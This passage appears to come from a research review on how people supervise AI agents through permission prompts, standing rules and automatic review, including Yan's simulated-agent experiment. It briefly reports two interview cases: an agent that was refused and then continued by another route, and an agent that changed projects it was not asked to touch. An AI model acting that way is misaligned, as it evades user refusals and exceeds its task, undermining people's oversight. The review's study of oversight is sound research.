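Authority is the dimension closest to a permission setting, but the survey did not ask participants to rate it. Wheeler and colleagues infer its importance from the written answers, and report that participants often wanted the AI to do much of the work while a human kept oversight or the final say. But only 8.8% of the classified answers explicitly asked for review, approval, choice or override. The question did not mention approval, so many people may not have thought of it. The question also went only to people who wanted at least some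 AI involvement. The answers show that some people separate doing the work from approving it, but not that most want an approval step.

Privacy concern was highest in mental health and personal finance, but it did not predict how much people wanted to delegate once the regression controlled for trust and the other factors. Privacy may matter less than people suppose. Alternatively, worrying about their data may make people trust the agent less, in which case the regression would show the effect under trust.

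All of these answers concern agents that the participants had not used for the task, at least not during the study. Wheeler and colleagues warn that preferences may change once people experience real errors and benefits. Their participants were also unusually comfortable with the technology, with 62% having a positive attitude to AI and 88% calling themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it.

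### What developers say they do at a prompt

Software developers were early users of agents, so they have real prompts to remember. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then turned what they heard into the answer options of a survey. Of the 115 people who completed it, eight said they had never noticed an agent asking for permission and skipped the questions about it. The other 107 gave these answers, among others:

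| What respondents said | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| They read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim them | 33.6% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They pay close attention to permissions | 70.1% |
| Their attention is limited or has declined | 25.2% |

Skimming and becoming less careful were separate answers, so it is a coincidence that both figures are 33.6%. In the same survey, 47.7% of respondents said they read requests carefully, while 70.1% of the same group said they pay close attention. Perhaps more people say they pay attention because they can do so without claiming to have read the words. An estimate of how many developers are careful could therefore differ by about 22 points depending on which question a researcher uses.

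Salerno and colleagues suspect that more than 33.6% have become less careful, because people may not notice or admit the change. One developer they interviewed had worried about permissions at first, but said that the requests all began to look similar and "I stopped caring". Another said that with three hours to deliver something, they would not read anything the agent produced.

Respondents did have firm views about particular kinds of access. Nearly all (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, and 82% were more willing when the agent worked in an isolated environment. Two thirds were less likely to approve a request that did not fit the task. 62% said they would never grant access to sensitive data, and 56% said the same about administrator rights. But they were answering in general terms, with no deadline or half-finished job on the screen. Yan's participants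 often approved actions after answering "never" in the survey, so developers who said "never" may also approve some of these requests in practice.

The interviews revealed mismatches that a list of permissions would miss. One developer gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it also changed others. Its permissions allowed this, but the developer didn't want it. Another developer refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued by a different route. The developer could not tell whether the new route respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues had drafted a survey question about unexpected behaviour but dropped it after a trial because the fixed answers were too restrictive, so there is no estimate of how common such cases are.

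For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about what they did before, during and after an agent's work. The researchers found four forms of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning the work with the agent, watching it in real time and reviewing the result.

The developers differed in how much they used the settings. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another used the default mode and had "not messed around with the configurations too much".

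The developers did most of their checking at the end, and they had found ways to shorten it. They skimmed, treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done, or took passing tests as proof that the code was right. When they knew little about the subject, some just trusted the agent. These shortcuts are reasonable for code that the developer can still change, but much less useful when an agent has already sent an email.

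Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, whereas 69% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they stay involved and interrupt, redirect or stop it when necessary. The two groups may have worked differently. The developers interviewed in 2025 gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly, and 12 of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The method may also matter, because ticking "interrupt the agent" on a list is easier than describing to an interviewer how one did it. Neither study has activity logs that could be used to test these explanations.

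### Careful with code, less careful with actions

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how closely they review an agent's code and its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review.

That is a gap in what people report, since an action such as reading a file of passwords may leave no trace in the code. But "at least one type" is an easy threshold to meet. The 61% would include a developer who approves file reads without checking them but studies every deletion, which may be a sensible way to divide attention.

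Wu and colleagues also found that developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of concerning practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. Learning about incidents seems unlikely to make people careless. The link may instead arise because heavy users both hear of more incidents and face more prompts, but a survey taken at one time can't establish that.

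Wu and colleagues found that the autonomy developers gave their agents varied more between developers than between activities. The other surveys found large differences between areas of life, but Wu and colleagues compared activities within software development, which have more in common than booking a flight and seeking emotional support. For a coding agent, knowing who the user is may therefore be more informative than knowing which part of the job they are doing.

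AI systems can now pass the attention checks that online surveys use to catch careless respondents, so some answers about how people supervise agents may be written by AI. Wu and colleagues received 583 submissions and kept 203. They removed 251 because the respondents had finished implausibly fast, and five because the answers identified the respondent as a bot or language model. Another submission included an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:".

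### What trust questionnaires ask

Many studies measure trust with a questionnaire instead of asking about particular permissions. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the standard one in 2000. It has 12 statements about an automated system, and people rate each from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Some statements express distrust, such as that the system is deceptive or that the person is wary of it, and others express confidence, such as that the system is dependable or reliable.

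All 12 statements are about the system as a whole. None mentions a particular action, an amount of money or whether a mistake can be undone. If someone would let an agent read their calendar but not delete anything from it, their single score would not show that distinction.

Other questionnaires divide trust into parts. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) lists five in Madsen and Gregor's questionnaire: perceived reliability, perceived technical competence, perceived understandability, faith and personal attachment. Some researchers ask a single question for each task. Wheeler and colleagues had participants rate their trust from 1 to 5, once for an AI agent doing the task, once for a human worker and once for the two working as a team. The agent averaged 3.02, the human worker 3.41 and the team 3.43.

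The 12-item questionnaire still works in some respects with current AI. According to *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure how well people use generative AI, McGrath and colleagues tested it on modern applications in 2025 and developed a three-item version. Scores on both versions changed when the researchers made a system more or less trustworthy. The short version also predicted whether people intended to rely on it.

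In Lee and See's chain, the intention to rely comes one step before reliance, and Wheeler and colleagues' results stop at a similar point. Trust was strongly associated with how much people wanted to delegate. Each extra point of trust went with about half a point more desired delegation on the 0-to-4 scale. But participants gave both ratings in the same sitting about the same imagined task, so anyone who tends to choose high numbers would raise both.

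There is less evidence about behaviour, and it is less consistent. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback* reports in its review of earlier work that many behavioural measures correlate highly with trust. But in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, students' reliance on AI did not match their trust in it. They attributed their low trust to invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics. Neither result concerns permission prompts, so it is still unclear how well a trust score predicts whether someone will tap "Allow".

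Researchers can also ask people how they use AI instead of how they feel about it. *Beyond AI Literacy* describes a questionnaire by Hou and colleagues that does this for problem-solving and distinguishes reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative use. It measures behaviour more directly than a trust score does, but it still relies on people to recognise and report their own thoughtless use.

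Salerno and colleagues' interviews suggest another reason why trust scores may predict approvals poorly. One developer said they trusted the tool, but "that doesn't mean it does what it claims to". Others paid less attention to prompts because the agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage. A developer using a sandbox could give the agent a very low trust score and still approve every request.

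## Why answers about preferences can mislead

The way a researcher asks a question can shape the answer, and so can being asked at all. Someone who says that an agent should never buy extras, then approves one, may therefore not have lied or changed their mind. Psychologists and economists have studied these effects for decades, but mostly with vaccinations, shopping and software updates, so how strongly they affect permission settings often has to be inferred.

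### Answers that cost nothing

In a survey, people can refuse to give an agent their passport number without having to book the flight themselves, or agree to share it without risking a leak. They therefore have little reason to weigh the convenience against the risk.

Economists measure this effect by comparing what people say they would pay for something with what they pay when the money is real. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) gathered 83 such comparisons from 28 studies. The median ratio of hypothetical to real value was 1.35, and in a few studies it was far higher.

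People usually overstate what they would pay for something when they don't have to hand over the money. Answers about permissions could err in either direction, because neither refusing nor approving a hypothetical request has consequences. Participants may refuse a request that they would approve if they had a flight to catch. They may also approve one that they would refuse if it involved their own bank account.

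Researchers can reduce the problem by attaching consequences to participants' answers. One common method is to pick one of a participant's answers at random and carry it out, so any answer might take effect. In a permission study, participants who withhold their passport number from the agent could have to fill in that part of the booking form themselves.

### Questions that put people on guard

Questions about privacy remind people of reasons to be careful, so they may answer the next questions more cautiously. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* used privacy questions to encourage this caution.

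The same study suggests that researchers can't undo the effect of a worrying question by subtracting a few points, because worry affects answers unevenly. Participants had named the areas of life in which privacy worried them. Those who named travel chose "always share" for 20% of travel data, compared with 36% among all participants, but they also chose "never" less often (4% compared with 11%). About 76% of their answers were "ask me next time", compared with 54% for everyone. Participants who named finance chose "always" for financial data about as often as everyone else, and those who named entertainment chose it slightly more often for entertainment data.

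Priming can also change what people do. *I never reuse passwords!* (Abels, Smith and Ortloff, 2025) describes experiments in which programmers wrote code to store passwords. Their performance depended heavily on whether the researchers had prompted them to think about security.

The easiest precaution is to ask about privacy last. To measure how much the order affects answers, a researcher can ask a random half of the participants about privacy first and the rest last.

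### Answers that make a good impression

People also tend to report the behaviour they think others approve of. Redmiles, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Asking for a Friend*, compared such answers with records of what people did. They found 11 messages that had urged users to update programs such as Firefox and Adobe Flash between 2009 and 2012. To see when home computers installed each update, they used 517,932 records from Symantec, a security company. They then showed each of 2,092 survey respondents one of the messages.

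Respondents said they would install the update within a week, and those asked to advise a friend recommended installing it immediately. But according to the records, most people took a few weeks to install it.

The real gap may be wider, because the researchers excluded computers that never installed the update. But the survey and the records came from different people, years apart, so some of the gap could reflect changing habits.

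Researchers sometimes ask participants about another person instead of themselves, to remove the pressure to look good. In this study, doing so made the answers match behaviour less closely, perhaps because participants thought they were being asked what one ought to do.

People with a history of updating were quicker to update in both the survey and the records, although the link was weaker in the records. For small features of the message, such as whether it mentioned a restart, the survey results had no consistent relationship to the records. A survey that compares two wordings of a permission prompt could therefore favor one that works no better in actual use.

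Abels and colleagues developed a 13-statement scale to identify people who answer surveys in ways that make them look good. The statements describe security and privacy behaviour that is either admirable but rare, or frowned upon but common. Someone who claims much of the admirable behaviour and denies the frowned-upon behaviour probably also describes themselves too favourably elsewhere in the survey. The scale correlated only moderately (0.43) with the best-known general scale of this kind, so the wish to look careful with computers is partly separate from the general wish to look good.

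Abels and colleagues tested the final scale only on people without a background in computing, which makes it less useful for research on coding agents. In an early trial, people with that background rated the social desirability of reading terms and conditions 6 out of 7, while others rated it 4. Developers would probably need a separate scale.

Another approach hides individual answers. Suppose a researcher gives half the participants a list of four harmless habits, and gives the other half the same list plus "I approve requests without reading them". Participants report only how many items apply to them. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.6, about half of the second group approve requests without reading them, but nobody has had to admit it individually. Because the method yields only a group figure, it can't show whether a particular participant's answer matches their log.

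Some people misreport because they didn't notice what they were doing. In *Can People Self-Report Security Accurately?*, Wash and colleagues (2017) recorded the behaviour of 122 people for six weeks and compared it with their survey answers. Relatively few behaviours correlated with the answers, and most of those were tasks that required a specific, regular action.

How carefully someone reads a prompt is unlikely to be that kind of behaviour. Nearly half of the developers Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they read permission requests carefully, and they may sincerely believe it even if it isn't true. A scale for detecting flattering answers wouldn't reveal that error, because the developers wouldn't be trying to flatter themselves.

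### The pull of the middle and the default

When an interface offers "allow", "ask" and "never", people who are unsure may pick "ask" because a middle option is easy to defend.

Simonson and Tversky (1992) showed in *Choice in Context* that adding an option can make an existing one more popular. When people chose between a 170-dollar camera and a 240-dollar one, half chose each. When another group could also choose a 470-dollar camera, 57% chose the 240-dollar one and 22% chose the cheapest. If people were just consulting a fixed ranking, the new camera could take buyers from the other two, but it shouldn't make either of them more popular.

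A preselected option also influences people's answers. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein asked 161 people whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed to donate, compared with 82% who stayed donors when they had to opt out and 79% who chose to donate when there was no default. People may read a default as advice, or keep it to save effort.

Most of the standing rules in Yan's experiment were ask rules, and so were most of the answers in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. Some participants surely wanted to decide each time, and others may have been avoiding a decision. To distinguish the two groups, a researcher could offer some participants only "allow" and "never", with neither preselected, and see which they choose.

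One solution is to record people's decisions separately from whether they want to be asked again, as *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* did with its four answer options. For banking tools, 51% of answers were "yes, but ask me next time" and 11% were "no, but ask me next time". A single "ask" option would have combined these answers and hidden how strongly people leaned towards sharing.

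### Opinions formed on the spot

Few people have thought about whether an agent should call an airport to confirm a flight. If asked, they can still answer within seconds, using whatever comes to mind. Their answer may be different next week because something else may come to mind.

People's answers predict their behaviour much better when their intentions are stable. In *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, Conner and Norman (2025) review research on this subject and cite a study in which intentions correlated 0.60 with later behaviour among people with stable intentions, and 0.27 among people with less stable ones. Squaring these correlations shows that intentions accounted for 36% of the variation in behaviour in the first group and 7% in the second.

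Researchers can find unstable answers by asking the same question twice, some weeks apart. If they have time for only one survey, it helps to ask how important the issue is to the person. Conner and Norman describe research on COVID-19 precautions that tested eight features of people's attitudes, such as certainty and knowledge. Importance was the only feature that still affected how well attitudes predicted behaviour after the researchers controlled for stability.

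Participants could also watch an agent handle a few requests before answering, or be allowed to say they have no view yet. Without that option, researchers can't tell a considered refusal from a guess in the data.

### Broad questions and narrow behaviour

The psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein argued that an attitude predicts behaviour well only when both are equally specific. Under their compatibility principle, the question and the behaviour should match in action, target, context and time. On Monday, Ruth answered a question about buying optional travel extras. On Thursday, the action was the same, but the time was different, the target was a lounge pass and the context was a two-hour delay.

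The textbook example is *Variables That Moderate the Attitude–Behavior Relation* (Davidson and Jaccard, 1979), a study of women's use of the contraceptive pill. The women's attitudes towards birth control in general correlated only 0.08 with whether they used the pill over the next two years, while their attitudes towards using the pill during those two years correlated 0.57.

By this standard, a question like "Do you trust AI agents?" should predict very little about whether someone taps "Allow". Yan's preference questions, which each described a particular action, should do better. Researchers could make the match closer by adding the amount, the recipient and the circumstances, but eventually they would be describing the prompt itself. A standing rule, however, covers a whole class of actions over many months, so a fairly broad question may be the right match for predicting which rule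 someone will set.

This principle partly explains a well-known puzzle about privacy. In *The Privacy Paradox* (2007), Norberg, Horne and Horne found that people disclosed more personal details when asked for them than they had earlier said they would. Commentators often take such results to mean that people don't really care about privacy, whatever they say in surveys.

The legal scholar Daniel Solove rejects that conclusion in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021). People who give a shop their address are judging one risk in one situation, often with little information and something to gain. This doesn't conflict with saying that privacy matters, which is a view about its value in general. Solove adds that managing one's privacy with every company is an endless task, and that people may give up on it even if they still care about privacy.

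This is a good reply to anyone who compares general concern with particular choices, but a less complete one to Norberg and colleagues, who asked about willingness to disclose. An intention to withhold a detail is already about behaviour, and some participants disclosed details they had said they would withhold. Similarly, with agents, someone can value privacy and still share a calendar without contradiction, but if they say "never buy extras" and then buy one, there is at least a conflict to explain.

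### From intention to action

Even a specific and sincere intention may not lead to action. *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experiments that strengthened people's intentions and then measured what they did. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations compared with a control group, and behaviour changed by 0.36. A campaign that persuades people to be stricter with their agents might therefore change their approvals only about half as much as their intentions.

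Something other than intentions may have caused part of the 0.36 change in behaviour. According to Conner and Norman, Webb and Sheeran also examined 15 experiments that had barely changed intentions, and behaviour still changed by 0.20. But experiments that changed intentions more also tended to change behaviour more, so intentions themselves do seem to influence behaviour.

Experiments like these can't show how often a particular person does what they planned. Conner and Norman address that question by combining the results of 465 studies, in which intentions correlated 0.42 with later behaviour. Attitudes towards the behaviour, meaning how good or bad people thought it was, had a weaker correlation of 0.30. Measurement error will account for some of the gap between these figures and a perfect correlation, because unreliable answers limit how high a correlation can be.

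Competing goals are another likely reason for the weak link between what people intend and what they do. In a review of research on physical activity, they weakened that link in six of nine tests. A permission prompt nearly always competes with another goal, because it interrupts whatever the person wanted the agent to finish. But most of this research concerns health habits, and going to the gym takes more effort than tapping "Don't allow". People may therefore act on their intentions more often at a prompt, or fail to for different reasons.

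### When the question changes the behaviour

A survey can also affect the behaviour it is supposed to predict. In one experiment, asking students whether they intended to exercise raised the share who reported exercising two months later from 14% to 26%. Wood, Conner and colleagues combined 116 tests of this effect, with almost 55,000 participants, in *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour* (2015).

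The average effect was 0.24 standard deviations, or 0.15 after correcting for the likelihood that studies with weak results had gone unpublished. If half of a group would have done something anyway, an effect of 0.15 would raise that share to roughly 57%. The effect was larger in laboratories (0.38) than in ordinary settings (0.17), and smaller when more time had passed. For risky or undesirable behaviour, it was indistinguishable from zero.

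Nobody is sure why it happens. A question might bring an existing attitude to mind, make people uneasy about falling short of their standards, or lead them to imagine the action and so find it more natural. Wood and colleagues found little support for any of these explanations.

Answering a survey about permissions may make people try to act consistently with their answers later. If so, their answers and decisions will agree more than they would have without the survey, and a study that collects both from the same people may understate the mismatch among people who weren't surveyed. Researchers can test for this with a comparison group that sees the same permission prompts but skips the survey. Any difference in approvals between the two groups must come from the survey or from chance.

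### Instructions against choices

A researcher who no longer trusts people's answers about their preferences might try to infer those preferences from their choices instead. Ellis and Huang (2026) tested this in *Should I State or Should I Show?* by comparing how well an AI model could act for people when it had either their written instructions or a record of their choices.

Participants first made 13 choices, each between two lotteries with stated prizes and odds. They then wrote instructions for a model that would make similar choices for them. Their earlier choices stayed on the screen, and they had at least 60 seconds to write. They also decided whether the model should act on their instructions or their earlier choices. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves, without knowing that the researchers would use these to score the model.

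Participants had a reason to take the instructions seriously, because a random draw at the end picked one decision, either their own or the model's, and they received whatever the lottery chosen in that decision paid. The analysis covered 267 people, after Ellis and Huang excluded 23 who had pasted text into their instructions and six whose instructions were useless, such as "select A".

For each person, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received only the 13 choices and another received only the instructions. Each copy's score was the share of the person's new choices that it predicted correctly.

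| What the model received | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |

The model predicted people's decisions more accurately from their choices than from their instructions. The difference was statistically significant but small, at three percentage points, or about 0.4 of the 13 lotteries per person. With no information about the person, the model could already predict 65% of decisions, partly because some of the lotteries had an obviously better option. Instructions improved on that baseline by two thirds as much as choices did.

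With two choices from difficult lotteries, the model matched the performance of the instructions. Two easy lotteries raised accuracy only to 68%, because most people choose the same way in them. A permission system that learned only from requests everybody approves would have the same problem.

Ellis and Huang conclude that people struggle to put their preferences into words. Their main evidence is that Claude's instructions did about as well as the choices themselves, so text can carry the information. Claude's instructions were also much longer, averaging 1,546 characters compared with 239 for the participants' instructions. But Claude was summarizing choices, while the participants were trying to describe what they wanted. The participants may have written worse instructions because they lacked the words, or because they had no clear preference to describe.

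Letting the model see people's choices helped most when those choices departed from standard economic theory. For example, suppose someone can have a prize for certain or an 80% chance of a larger one. Then suppose the options are a 25% chance of the first prize or a 20% chance of the larger one. The theory predicts the same preference both times, because both chances have been divided by four. But many people take the certain prize in the first case and gamble on the larger one in the second. Each participant had four opportunities to show a reversal of this general type, in either direction. Choices and instructions worked about equally well for participants who showed no reversals, and the advantage of choices was about six points larger for those who showed all four.

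Choices worked better for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, and the two methods tied for the rest. Leaving out the ties, 56% of participants picked the method that worked better for them, which was not significantly different from guessing. Most had picked the method they expected to do better, but their expectations were often wrong. Designers who let people choose between writing rules and having an agent learn from their approvals can't assume people will choose well.

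Ellis and Huang found similar results when they repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, but the two models differed when the two kinds of information pointed to different lotteries. Claude followed the written instructions in 67% of these conflicts and GPT-5.4 in 49%. The researchers suspect that differences in training explain this, though they didn't test it. Two products with the same information about a person could therefore act differently because of a decision the person never sees.

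### Is behaviour the truer record?

Ellis and Huang's experiment can't establish that people's choices reveal what they want and that surveys only obscure it, because it used choices as the correct answers. If someone wrote that they always prefer the safer lottery and then took the risky one by mistake, the experiment counted the risky choice as their preference and the written instruction as an error. The new lotteries were also close variants of the old ones, which favoured a model that had seen the old choices. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that when stated and revealed preferences differ, a person's true preference may be unclear.

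Their participants also had time to choose, and the screen showed the average payment and the odds of the top prize for each lottery. People answering an agent's prompts often have neither the time nor comparable information. A hasty approval may show only that the person wanted to dismiss the prompt, but a model trained on many such approvals would learn to treat them as real consent.

Defaults also make it hard to infer what people want. In Johnson and Goldstein's study, 42% of people were willing to be organ donors when they had to opt in, compared with 82% when they had to opt out, although the choice itself was the same. At least one of these figures must be wrong as a measure of how many people want to be donors. Similarly, an unchanged setting on someone's agent could reflect what they want or only the default.

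People may also misunderstand what they are approving. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, participants shared data they wrongly thought was necessary almost as often as data they correctly thought was necessary. They may have wanted to share only what was needed, but their mistaken approvals suggest they were willing to share more.

These answers came from vignettes, but real prompts can cause the same confusion. If Ruth approves a 25-dollar charge for a lounge pass because she thinks it pays for her ride, her click is weak evidence that she wants the pass. Her answer on Monday, given without a deadline, may be closer to what she wants.

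Researchers can test an approval the way they test a survey answer, by changing something that shouldn't matter. They can give people more time, preselect a different button, or explain the action in plainer words. If Ruth still approves the lounge pass, her approval deserves more weight than what she said on Monday. If she approves it only when "Allow" is already selected, the logged approval reflects the screen's design rather than her preference.

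## Experiments with a simulated agent

The surveys recorded people's preferences but not their answers to permission prompts, while a product's log records only the answers. With a scripted agent, a researcher can collect both from the same people by asking what they want and then presenting everyone with the same purchases and deletions. Yan ran an experiment of this kind on August 4 and 5, 2026, with 113 US residents who did not work in the software industry. The money, messages and bank account were imaginary.

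### A scripted day

Participants read about a near-future assistant with access to email, a calendar, transport and banking. They then answered eight questions, two for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. They could answer "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never", which match the standing rules "allow", "ask" and "never".

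In the first three categories, one question described something the person had requested, such as paying a small, necessary fee, and the other described the assistant's own idea, such as buying an optional add-on. Both questions about private information described the assistant reading something nobody had asked it to read.

The study's software had assigned each participant to one of three groups at the start:

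- The approval group answered a runtime prompt for every action.
- The review group had a model that let some actions run and sent the rest to the participant.
- The rules group set one standing rule for each of the four categories before the day began, with nothing preselected.

All three groups supervised the same 18 actions, spread over a morning of email and calendar tasks, an afternoon trip to the airport and an evening of loose ends. Eleven actions served the day's stated goals, such as booking a 35-dollar airport ride and replying to a dinner host. The other seven were overreach. Each action had the same plain description in every group, including the amount, recipient or data involved. For the rules group, five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time, fell outside the four categories and always ran.

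At the end, participants rated five statements about the experience and reviewed the actions that had gone ahead. The session took about 11 minutes and paid 10 dollars.

Both automated systems worked better than they would in a product. The review group's model, Claude Sonnet 5, had judged each action once, before the study, and could only allow it or pass it on. It allowed none of the seven overreach actions, so this group's results don't show what happens when a reviewer misses one. The rules group's categories had been checked by hand. When Yan separately tested a model that sorts tools into categories by their descriptions, simulated "never" rules failed to block 14% of the tools they should have blocked and blocked 4% of the others.

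### Standing rules blocked the least

The rules group let through more overreach than either of the others.

| | Approval group | Review group | Rules group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Runtime prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment for the actions and their order, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automatic review (3.2 to 25.8). In a day with seven overreach actions, standing rules let through about 1.4 more per person than approval of every action did, and 1.0 more than automatic review did.

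Neither interval includes zero, but a study that makes several comparisons is more likely to find a difference by chance. Yan therefore corrected for six tests, which was stricter than the registered plan required. After the correction, the difference from the approval group remained significant (p = 0.009), but the difference from the review group narrowly did not (p = 0.068). The evidence that standing rules protected people less than approving every action is fairly good, but the comparison with automatic review needs a larger sample.

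The rules group's weaker blocking did not come with a clear time saving. The group saw about 40% fewer prompts than the approval group, but the 13 seconds it saved could easily be due to chance (the estimate ranges from 46 seconds less to 21 seconds more). On average, its members spent about 98 seconds answering prompts, which leaves about 31 seconds for setting four rules. Yan expects savings to build up over longer use, since people set the rules up only once. That seems likely if people leave their rules alone, but an 11-minute session can't test it.

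People who wrote their own rules also did not get outcomes closer to their earlier answers. Outcomes matched the answers to the eight questions in 75.2% of cases in the approval group and 74.1% in the review group. The rules group was 3.3 points below the review group, with an interval from 10.8 points below to 4.2 above. The data supported neither of Yan's advance predictions, that standing rules would save time and that they would match people's preferences better than automatic review.

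The groups were up to 20 points apart when correctness was defined by the task, but they did not differ reliably when it was defined by what participants had said they wanted.

### From preference to rule

The rules group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules. Of the 35 members, 16 chose it for all four categories and another 15 chose it for three. Yan interprets this as a gap between expressing a preference and committing to a rule. Someone can know what they want in cases they have considered and still be unwilling to apply one answer to every future case.

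Participants' answers from a few minutes earlier show where the ask rules came from. Yan does not give the number of ask rules in the second row (10) or how the 26 decisive rules divide among the three rows, but both follow from the other counts.

| Two answers in the same category | Cases | Became "ask" | Became "allow" or "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "ask" | 52 | 51 | 1 |
| Both "allow" or both "never" | 22 | 10 | 12 |
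| Different from each other | 66 | 53 | 13 |
| Total | 140 | 114 | 26 |

People who answered "allow" to both questions or "never" to both had the clearest reason to set a decisive rule. Only 11 of those 22 cases became the corresponding rule, while ten became "ask" and one became the opposite of what the person had said. This is the clearest form of the commitment gap, but it accounts for only 10 of the 114 "ask" rules.

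Most of the others have a simpler explanation. In 51 cases, the person had wanted to be asked about both examples and then set the rule to "ask". In another 53, the person had answered differently for the two examples, often perhaps because only one was part of the job. Like Ruth with her single rule for spending, these people may have picked "ask" because neither "allow" nor "never" suited both examples.

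Users might therefore commit more often if the menu offered finer options. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) tested such a menu with ConLeash, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. When an agent tries to email a report, many interfaces offer to allow the email tool once or always, and "always" covers any attachment to any recipient. ConLeash offers narrower permissions that limit which files the agent may attach and who may receive them. It then prompts the user again only when an action falls outside those limits.

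Sixteen people tried both kinds of interface. They granted narrow "always allow" permissions 3.5 times as often as permissions for a whole tool, and 15 preferred ConLeash, while one was undecided. This fits the idea that people avoid broad rules because they are broad. But the test was small, and Li and colleagues ran it on their own system and counted only decisions to allow. More standing permissions are an improvement only if people still want the actions those permissions cover.

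Coarse categories can't explain everything in Yan's data. Both actions involving private information were overreach, so choosing "never" for that category could only have helped, but ten people chose it and 23 chose "ask". They couldn't have known in advance what would come up that day, and someone might reasonably expect that an assistant will one day need to read a message to find an address.

Yan suggests that interfaces show people examples of the actions an ask rule would send to them for approval, with an estimate of how often this would happen. After a person approves several actions for the same recipient, the agent could propose a narrower rule for them to confirm. For actions that are easy to undo, a short countdown could replace the prompt, and the action would go ahead unless the person cancelled it. The experiment did not test any of these suggestions.

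### From rule to decision

In the rules group, 148 overreach actions went ahead, and participants had explicitly approved nine in ten of them at a prompt. Of the group's 35 members, 33 approved at least one.

The other groups approved the same actions less often. The last column of the table below gives the lowest approval rate the rules group could have had if every member had seen every prompt.

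| Overreach action | Approval group | Review group | Rules group | Rules group, lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% | 89% |
| Add 12-dollar travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% | 54% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% | 49% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% | 43% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% | 43% |
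| Buy a 25-dollar lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% | 49% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% | 54% |

Nearly everybody approved the airport call, so it counts as overreach only because the task did not mention it. A permission system that blocked it would have annoyed most of these people. The pattern holds without the call, with approval rates of 32%, 40% and 61%.

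The last column addresses an objection that Yan raises. Members of the rules group saw a prompt only if they had chosen "ask" for that category, while the other groups saw prompts for all seven actions. If the people most opposed to an action had set "never" and so seen no prompt, the approval rate among the rest would look too high. But even if everyone who saw no prompt would have refused, including those who had set "allow", the rules group would still have approved 54% of the actions, more than either of the other groups, and would have had the highest rate for each of the seven. Selective exposure probably inflates the 67%, but it can't account for the whole difference. It doesn't affect the comparison of blocking rates, which counts every overreach action whether or not a prompt appeared.

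Too many prompts can't be the reason people who had written their own rules approved more, because the approval group saw the most prompts and approved the fewest overreach actions. Haste also looks unlikely, since the rules group took about 9 seconds over each prompt and the approval group about 8. Differences in earlier preferences explain very little. When Yan adjusted for them, the gap in approvals between the rules group and the review group shrank only from 20.6 points to 19.5.

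People who have set a rule may feel that they have already dealt with the risk, so they treat a prompt as a formality that their own rule produced. Or the prompts may have meant different things to different groups. The review group was told that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure of, which is a mild warning, but the approval group was even stricter without one. Both explanations are guesses, because participants were not asked for their reasons.

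Participants' earlier survey answers predicted their decisions to some extent. They approved 24 of the 56 prompted overreach actions (43%) that matched an earlier "never", and 17 of the 35 participants did so at least once. For the 112 actions that matched an earlier "allow" or "ask", the approval rate works out at 70%.

The wording of the questions may explain some of these reversals. The survey asked about an add-on "you didn't ask for" and about financial accounts "which you didn't ask it to open". The action descriptions at runtime left this detail out, so participants who saw a proposal to add 12-dollar travel insurance or read recent bank transactions had to notice for themselves that nobody had requested it. Some of the 24 approvals may have come from people who still thought an assistant should never buy unrequested extras but didn't realise they were looking at one.

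The questions were also more general than the actions, and under the compatibility principle, general questions predict specific decisions poorly. Someone asked about "an old record of yours" might picture a tax return or a birth certificate, which is harder to part with than an old work timesheet. Asking about the timesheet itself, in the same words as the prompt, would have shown whether people had changed their minds or had pictured a different record.

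### How much one scripted day can show

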